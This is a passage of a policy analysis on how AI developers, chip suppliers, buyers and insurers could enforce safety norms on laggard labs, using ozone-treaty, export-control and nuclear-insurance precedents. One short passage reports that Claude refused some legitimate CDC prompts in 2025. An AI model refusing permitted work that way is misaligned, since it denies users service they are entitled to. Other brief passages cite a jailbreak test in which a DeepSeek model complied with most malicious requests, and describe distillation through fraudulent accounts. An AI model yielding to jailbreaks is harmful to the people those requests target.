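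One threat from inside the treaty worked quickly. Mauritania had repeatedly failed to report its baseline data, and the committee recommended revoking its developing-country status, which would have ended its access to the Fund. The data arrived within days, according to Victor, though reporting data is much easier than closing a factory.

Lundberg and colleagues also found that countries used more CFCs relative to their limits after signing a trade agreement, unless the agreement had an ozone clause. Whether the clause was enforceable made no difference. They thought this was because most countries were already well within their limits, so there were no violations to punish.

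### Smuggling and the CFC-11 emissions

The ten-year delay for developing countries left a legal supply of CFCs while owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still wanted them. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones because the treaty didn't limit recycled chemicals. The OECD cites an estimate that 20,000 tons were smuggled each year, about a tenth of what developing countries were still using, and a report that for a time only cocaine was worth more than smuggled CFCs on the streets of Miami. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licenses for all imports and exports of the chemicals, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

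A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production after 2010. A 2019 study led by the atmospheric chemist Matthew Rigby traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

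China had joined, taken the Fund's money and officially phased out the chemical, so neither the threshold nor the trade ban could have prevented the violation. It also shows how long cheating can go undetected even when anyone can sample the air. The members responded in November 2019 by encouraging one another to find and report illegal production. EIA, a campaign group, says in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that the members' own reviews after the episode found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

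### What AI developers could copy

A coalition of AI developers could delay its obligations until its members held a stated share of the industry, but it would have to choose the measure carefully. The four September endorsers of pacing would pass a two-thirds threshold if it counted only the chips used by the five big American labs, but would fall far short if it counted all the world's chips. As with China and India, either count could also leave out developers that are small now but will be large in five years.

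The exemption for non-members that comply is probably the easiest part to copy. A cloud company could rent chips to any developer that passed a safety test, even one that hadn't joined the coalition. This would weaken the objection that the coalition exists to shut out rivals, though cloud companies would still face antitrust risk if they agreed with each other on the policy.

Aid could help small developers that can't afford to follow a norm. In the earlier example of a $200 million testing norm, the four large developers could cover the ten small ones' full costs with 1% of their own revenue. Aid looks much less practical for pacing, because the payment would also have to replace what the holdout gains from slower rivals. A court might also see the payment as buying off a competitor.

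The trade ban is harder to copy because states can lawfully restrict trade, while companies generally can't lawfully organize a boycott. The ban also protected the members' own industries, whereas a cloud company that turns away a developer just loses a customer.

Few companies made CFCs, and few train the most capable AI models, so the comparison holds up fairly well here. But anyone can copy a model that its developer has published for download. There is also no substitute for a more capable model that does the same work more safely at about the same price. The lack of a substitute hardly matters for a norm that requires resident evaluators, because they are cheap, but pacing would require a developer to give up the product itself.

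Verification was also easier for ozone. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) attributes much of the Protocol's success to limits on directly measurable quantities, with trade statistics and atmospheric samples used to check what countries reported. Chips can be counted in a similar way, but atmospheric sampling would not detect an unreleased model.

Ozone negotiators could also give latecomers time. China's consumption nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, to 90,900 tons, but the European Community alone cut more than 300,000 tons over the same period, so the total still fell. If the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable model, restraint by others can't offset one developer that races ahead. A grace period might then be safe only for a developer too far behind to catch up with the leaders before it ended.

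## Whether compute suppliers could shut out a laggard

Companies can't impose a trade ban, but a few of them sell chips that AI developers would find very hard to replace. Building and running a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of these specialized chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. Chips are also harder to obtain from rivals than algorithmic ideas, which leak, or engineers, who change jobs. Withholding compute is therefore the most likely way to shut a developer out of frontier AI.

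### From lithography to the cloud

Several industries have to do their part before a developer can train a model, and most of them are small.

| Step | Main companies | Could they single out one AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | No, they sell to chip factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all of it | Hardly |
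| Making the chips | TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | Only a developer that designs its own chips |
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, with more than half of the computing power sold, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Yes, if they know who the final buyer is |
| Owning the chips and renting them out | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which own 71% | Yes, if the developer rents |

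The suppliers with the fewest competitors are the least able to target a single AI developer. ASML could eventually stop nearly all advanced chipmaking, but it couldn't cut off just one developer, because its machines are also used to make chips for phones and laptops. A cloud company can quickly lock out one customer, but that customer may find another provider. Nvidia falls somewhere between the two, and it doesn't always deal with the final user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip vendors often deliver to companies that assemble servers and resell them.

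The biggest clusters are at least easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power each site's computers can draw. In November 2026 the largest was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the true order may differ. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power.

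### Tenants and owners

Anthropic and OpenAI are tenants at two of those three sites. The next table, based mostly on Epoch AI's research, shows how much the five big American developers depend on others.

| Developer | Source of its compute | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Amazon and Google, and now also from SpaceX | Cloud companies |
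| Google DeepMind | Google owns most of it and designs its own chips | The factories that make Google's chips |
| Meta | Meta owns most of it but also rents from Google and CoreWeave | Chip sellers, for new chips only |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX owns most of it | Chip sellers, for new chips only |

The developers that are easiest to cut off had therefore already endorsed pacing in September. Meta, which declined, is among the hardest to cut off. It had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and its AI lab used about 1 million. If every cloud company refused to serve Meta, the lab could still run on Meta's own chips, though Meta would have less compute left for the systems that choose its ads.

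Meta couldn't keep up for long without new chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A holdout that started level with rivals growing that fast, but couldn't get any new chips, would have a quarter of their compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. But to cut Meta off, Nvidia, AMD and every other seller would have to refuse to supply it, and TSMC would have to refuse to make the chips Meta designs itself.

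Control over compute might do more to hold a coalition together than to enlarge it. SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. If all three joined a pacing agreement, SpaceX could withhold part of the compute of a customer that broke the agreement. But a supplier that wanted to race could also withhold compute from a customer that was keeping the agreement.

### Terms a supplier could set

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, describes how cloud companies could police AI development. Heim and his colleagues want providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. They think a provider could recognize a large training run without reading the customer's files, by using billing records and technical data such as the number of chips a customer has linked together. The proposal assumes that a government would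 write the rules, but a private coalition could use the same steps.

1. The cloud contract requires any customer that trains a model above a stated size to follow the norm, for instance by letting evaluators in before release.
2. The provider checks who owns the customer and whether it is renting on somebody else's behalf.
3. The customer reports large training runs in advance, and the provider compares the reports with its own usage data.
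4. If the customer breaks the terms, the provider gives it a deadline, then moves it down the queue for new chips, and finally suspends its service.

Developers can't easily hide a large training run from the company that rents them the chips. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40% of their theoretical speed. Few customers have any other reason to link so many chips for so long. But the provider can't tell from electricity use whether the developer has tested the model properly, so someone else has to check that.

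American policy on customer checks has since shifted from general oversight toward keeping chips from China. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, but it never came into force in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in those countries.

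Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for counting as significant at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or only about 760 H100s. Data centers that share their workload through a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's workload across linked sites. The rule also applies if a data center changes its use after buying the chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

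A coalition could borrow all three ideas and apply them to developers that refuse the safety norm instead of companies headquartered in China. Refusal would be harder to check, because finding out whether a developer tests its models properly takes an expert with access, whereas the location of a company's headquarters is usually a matter of record (though its real owners may not be).

Suppliers could also ration a holdout instead of excluding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for some chips to reach China, subject to conditions. The exports must not delay supply to American customers, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must screen remote users. A coalition might similarly have suppliers serve members first and cap what holdouts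 get. A supplier is more likely to carry out a threat to ration than a threat to exclude, because it keeps some of the sales.

### What refusing costs a supplier

A shortage makes it much cheaper for a supplier to refuse a holdout. Suppose a chip company can make 1 million chips this year and has orders for 1.3 million. If it turns away a holdout that wants 200,000, it can sell those chips to other customers and lose almost nothing. If it has orders for only 900,000, it loses the whole sale. In a shortage, even a short delay hurts the holdout. A developer whose compute would otherwise quadruple every year has about 29% less than planned if its chips arrive three months late.

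The shortage also affects where a holdout can get compute. The top labs still use a minority of the world's AI compute, which leaves plenty for a holdout to bid for, but Epoch AI thinks their share may grow a great deal within a few years. The holdout would then have fewer alternatives, at least if it could not buy chips that rivals had already reserved.

A chip company that enforced a pacing norm would lose revenue from both the customer it turned away and its compliant customers, who would need fewer chips in a slower race. Resident evaluators don't reduce anybody's demand for chips, so compute suppliers should be much readier to enforce a norm on evaluators than one on pacing. However, a single developer's refusal does the least damage when the norm concerns evaluators.

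Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models themselves, so they might gain more from weakening a rival than they would lose in rent by cutting it off. Independent suppliers such as CoreWeave don't develop competing models, so they would lose a customer without that gain.

Suppliers have so far not taken a common position. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch in September 2026 where executives agreed on a voluntary safety accord, but neither company signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Google did. The accord sets no penalties, so Nvidia's signature doesn't oblige it to refuse anyone chips. Microsoft and Amazon may have had reasons for not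 signing that were unrelated to renting compute to laggards. Still, a coalition that wanted to deny laggards cloud computing would need both companies, since Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon is one of Anthropic's.

### Export controls as a test of exclusion

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. This is by far the largest attempt to deny developers compute, and the US government has customs officers and prosecutors to enforce it, which a private coalition would not have.

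The controls have left Chinese developers very short of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI separately forecast that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

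The chips that Huawei does make are also less efficient and harder to use than Western chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and draws up to 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing power for 18% of its electricity, so each unit of computing takes roughly two and a half times as much electricity. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

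The US government can also give away much of this advantage by loosening its export licensing policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The chip export controls are a poor test of whether exclusion changes behavior, because they target a country, and a Chinese developer can't regain access by adopting a safety norm. The ozone treaty exempted outsiders that followed its rules, which gave them a reason to comply. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such reason, so their conduct is little evidence of what a conditional cutoff would achieve. The controls do show how much a cutoff can hurt developers and how much compute gets past it.

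### Smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

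Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators pressed Huang for the number of chips that went to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them, and he did not give one. One criminal case gives some idea of the scale. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips, a tenth of the number SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

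Investigators have yet to settle much of the Megaspeed case, but it suggests how a company can get around a supplier's checks. McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says that in October 2023 the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later a newly created Singapore owner took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars of chips, which needed no license because on paper the buyer was from Singapore.

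In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks one of these suppliers may have been a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American affiliate, which could legally buy chips in the United States. If this account is right, a buyer that a chip designer refuses can still get the designer's chips through its other customers. A supplier that wanted to shut out a holdout would also have to bind its resellers, much as Visa bound the banks.

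In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". His critics suspect that Nvidia didn't try very hard. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), accused him of putting national security at risk to boost profits. Whether Nvidia was unable or unwilling to stop smuggling, a private coalition would have trouble getting suppliers to police its norm, which would have less legal backing than export controls and leave suppliers with the same temptation to sell.

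Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, which was mostly legal for years because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use. The *Financial Times* reported, in an account that Anthropic cites, that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The November rule is meant to close the gap on remote use. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule is too new to know how well it works. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks, the US government can't find out how developers evade its rules.

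An American holdout would find most of this harder. It couldn't easily hide a few hundred thousand smuggled chips in the United States, because the data center housing them would show up in permits and satellite images. Smuggling therefore mainly helps developers whose own government tolerates it.

### How far behind the outsiders are

A coalition has reason to care about developers it can't reach, because customers may turn to them for anything dangerous that members stop offering. This leakage is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

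By late 2026 the best of these models were close behind the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' October index but only 4 behind Google's best model. Points don't convert neatly into months, but Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. These comparisons leave out the leaders' unreleased models.

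A lag this short is surprising given how little of the world's compute has gone to China. Anthropic gives some credit to talented Chinese researchers but mainly blames smuggled chips, rented chips and copying. It competes with these developers and has lobbied for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that explanation. Good engineering under pressure could explain more of the short lag than Anthropic allows, though Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute.

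The copying method is *distillation*. A developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Leading labs forbid this, but Anthropic says Chinese labs get around the ban by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation still takes a fair amount of compute, so limits on chips also limit copying.

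Distillation shortens the lag but probably can't reverse it, because a model trained only on another model's answers has little left to learn once it has caught up. If the coalition slows, the copier also slows as it gets close, and it can overtake only with its own research and chips. A developer can also keep its best model away from copiers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. But rivals then see less of what the developer has built, so a coalition member could race undetected for longer.

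### What a lead of some months can pay for

Even a short lead gives defenders time. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If anyone can download a similarly skilled model six months later, those bugs will already be fixed in updated copies of the browser. A coalition norm that withholds a dangerous ability can therefore be worth having even if everyone eventually gets that ability.

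But the lead also limits how much the coalition can slow down. Let *L* be the lead, counted in months of progress at full speed. Let *v* be the outsiders' speed and *s* the coalition's, both as fractions of full speed. The coalition keeps its lead for:

*L* / (*v* − *s*) months

The table uses a lead of six months.

| Outsiders' speed | Coalition pauses | Coalition at half speed | Coalition at three-quarters speed |
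|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 20 months | 10 years |
| 50% | 12 months | Lead never shrinks | Lead grows |

In the first row, the coalition gives up exactly six months of progress in every column and can choose only how quickly to do so. Cutting off outsiders' chips slows them as well as lengthening the coalition's lead. For example, if the coalition works at half speed, slowing outsiders by a fifth extends the time before they catch up from 12 months to 20. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would multiply every finite figure in the table by two to four.

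A coalition can become unable to afford a safety norm while it still has a lead. Suppose customers will pay 5% more for each month by which the coalition's models are ahead, and the norm adds 20% to the coalition's costs and prices. With a six-month lead, customers accept up to 30% extra, so the coalition can afford the norm. If copying cuts the lead to three months, they accept only 15%, and some leave for an outsider's model. If the lead starts at six months but the norm also holds the coalition to half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. After four months, the lead is down to four months, and customers will pay only the 20% that the norm adds. The coalition can therefore afford the norm for only a third of the year that the table allows.

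In the arithmetic, developers outside the coalition have no restraint of their own, and their actual record is fairly poor. In a government test that Anthropic cites, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Moonshot has done better in at least one respect. The Next Web's October 2026 article "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model that kept the rest. People who download the model can train it further and may be able to restore what Moonshot took out, though that takes more work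 than switching off a refusal. No American coalition or chip supplier is known to have asked for the change, and Moonshot got no chips in return.

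## Whether buyers, insurers and employees can raise a laggard's costs

Chip suppliers could stop a developer from training a model, while customers, insurers and employees can usually only make it more expensive to build and sell one. But most of them don't compete with the developer, so their refusal to deal with it looks less like an attack on a rival.

How much pressure buyers, insurers and employees must apply depends on the norm. In the earlier examples, a testing norm cost each developer $200 million a year, while getting a holdout to accept a slower pace required a penalty of at least $16 billion a year.

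### What buyers can demand

A buyer can write a safety norm into its contracts and refuse to deal with developers that don't follow it. The contract has to name something definite, such as a test or a published standard. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for governing AI mainly through standards that companies, researchers and civil society groups write together. They concede that these standards are voluntary, but a large customer can change that by making compliance with one a condition of purchase.

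Suppose a holdout sells businesses $10 billion of AI services a year and keeps half of that as profit. If customers responsible for 4% of those sales left, it would lose $200 million a year in profit, enough to make it follow the testing norm. If every business customer left, it would lose $5 billion a year, less than a third of the penalty needed to make it follow the pacing norm.

Buyers give up little by insisting on a norm if a compliant developer sells an equally good product. That was roughly true for pacing in late 2026, because the September endorsers had the leading models. However, most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to others, so a buyer may rely on other buyers to insist. Buyers probably enforce norms more reliably when the norms protect them directly, for instance by keeping their data secure.

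American agencies already make demands of that kind. Anthropic needed authorization under FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, before agencies could use its Claude models for sensitive unclassified work. It also went through 18 months of vetting for clearance to work on classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These checks do little for people outside the government, but they show that a developer will accept long inspections to reach a big customer.

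Safeguards can also inconvenience public buyers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

Buyers have little power over Meta because it earns little from AI. A boycott by AI customers would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the September endorsers, far more.

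### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against a developer that wanted to limit how customers used its model. American defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses."

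Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This purchasing condition ruled out a safety norm, because a developer could sell to the Pentagon only by dropping its own limits on lawful uses.

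Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He also designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

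OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The Pentagon could punish Anthropic with little harm to itself because it had other suppliers. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or settle for a weaker model.

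The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of July. But if the wider bans stood, Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. A loss of $3 billion would be nearly 5% of its annualized July revenue.

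The pressure also spread to companies that had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that the software maker Figma, which had built features for federal customers on Claude, told investors the dispute could hurt its government sales. A buyer that wanted to enforce a safety norm could likewise put pressure on a developer through other vendors, much as Visa reached shops through their banks.

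Two courts then disagreed about the designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government. The officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendors.

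On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable, given Anthropic's refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same two judges had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough.

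On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

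The Pentagon punished Anthropic, but the company kept its two limits. Other developers could still see what had happened, and trade associations told Lin's court that government contractors feared similar treatment. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its safety views could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). It also listed lost revenue and damage to its reputation as possible results of government action (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

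A government that favored safety norms could use its purchasing to enforce them, and its legal position would be stronger if it only chose its own suppliers. But in 2026 the largest public buyer involved in a dispute over such norms made restraint more costly for developers.

### How an insurer could charge for carelessness

Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whom to cover, for which losses and at what price, a process called *underwriting*. It can inspect a developer and charge it more for poor practices, or refuse to cover it. It can also add an *exclusion*, a clause that removes certain losses from the policy. An insurer's refusal is much more serious under a *mandate*, a law that requires companies to buy cover.

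Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when an insurer's inspections and prices outweigh this moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers already punish unreliable products, but a developer gets little reward for spending heavily to prevent a rare disaster, partly because rivals can copy much of the research. Its managers also have to show results every quarter, and startup founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer does not have to choose between spending on safety and on a faster model. European rules also require large insurers to hold enough capital to survive all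 but about one year in 200, which forces them to think about rare disasters.

Suppose an insurer offers $20 billion of catastrophe cover and puts the yearly chance of paying the full amount at 1% for a developer that follows the testing norm and 2% for one that doesn't. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premiums are $200 million and $400 million, and the difference is just enough to bind the holdout to that norm. Binding it to a pacing norm would take a difference of $16 billion. To charge that much more, the insurer would have to believe that racing raised the yearly chance of a full claim by 80 percentage points, and no insurer would cover such a company.

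A developer could also go without insurance, although its customers might object. Trout notes that developers can hardly do business with large companies unless they carry general liability and cyber policies. Corporate buyers therefore already give insurers some power over developers, but only if most insurers ask for the same safety measures, because otherwise a developer can buy its policy from the least demanding one.

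### The exclusions of 2026

In 2026 many insurers were more interested in avoiding AI risks than in pricing them. Most older policies didn't mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favor, so an insurer could end up paying for AI accidents it had never meant to cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers' interest in excluding AI had grown by July.

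By September, thousands of general liability policies included an exclusion for generative AI produced by ISO, an organization that drafts standard policy wording (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The exclusion can leave a gap in cover for any business that uses generative AI in its work. The market was still divided that month, and most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

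John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But exclusions kept spreading, and by November they were appearing in professional liability policies too (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

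An exclusion like ISO's does little to bind a holdout, because it mostly affects businesses that use AI and removes their cover however careful the developer is. It might help indirectly if those businesses asked developers to cover their losses, since a careful developer could promise this more cheaply. OpenAI and Microsoft have promised since 2023 to defend business customers against some copyright claims.

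Insurance that requires developers to pass an inspection would separate careful developers from careless ones. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, markets insurance together with a standard for AI agents. Other startups and large insurers such as Munich Re also sell AI insurance. When Trout wrote in December 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents. They gave developers a reason to make reliable products, but probably not to slow down or prepare for a catastrophe.

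### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

Trout's best precedent for insuring against catastrophes is the American nuclear power industry. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every operator, including those with good safety records. The operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers).

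A nuclear plant operator has to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). INPO's inspections help determine the operator's premium, so a bad grade costs the operator money as well as embarrassing it. The inspections also show NEIL which plants are dangerous without NEIL having to inspect them all itself.

Like the chemical makers, INPO works mainly through peer pressure, but the government backs it. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke an operator's license. Trout thinks the government's power was important in making self-regulation work, and reports an argument that operators need a standing threat of stricter rules to keep it working.

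Insurance had not prevented Three Mile Island. Operators already carried liability cover from another company, American Nuclear Insurers, which seems to have monitored them fairly seriously. Nobody can tell how many accidents there would have been without that cover. Since 1975, operators had also been required to help pay for one another's largest accidents, but only after they happened. Trout thinks that premiums paid in advance gave operators a stronger reason to police each other. The shock of Three Mile Island could explain the change equally well, because the accident and the new premiums came so close together.

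Nuclear operators also had less to gain from free riding than AI developers do. In 1979 they were mostly utilities with their own territories and regulated prices, so a careless operator could not take many customers from a careful one. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could plausibly make developers test their models or host resident evaluators, but limits on the pace of development would be much harder to enforce.

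### Losses too large to insure

An AI disaster could easily cost more than any insurer would pay. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of roughly $1.1 trillion, which must also cover claims from hurricanes and car crashes. Most policies already exclude war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against the worst disasters AI might cause.

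Trout replies that measures against a $20 billion accident should also reduce the chance of a much larger one, to the extent that they share causes. This seems right for a disaster caused by poor security or sloppy testing. It is less convincing for one that only a far more capable model could cause, because insurers would have no smaller accidents to learn from. Trout has also suggested that the government could cover uninsurable disasters and charge each developer according to its risk.

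Large developers can also do without insurers. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so any of them could have paid a $20 billion claim. Trout thought startups such as Anthropic might not survive a claim that size, but Anthropic's annualized revenue has since grown from about $2 billion to $65 billion.

Trout accepts most of this objection, and doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He wants insurance to make an outsider look hard at rare disasters, and a company that insures itself avoids that scrutiny. He therefore recommends a law that requires developers to buy catastrophe cover and forbids *pure captives*, insurers that a company owns and uses to insure only itself. Ideally, a few major developers would all buy from one specialized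 mutual.

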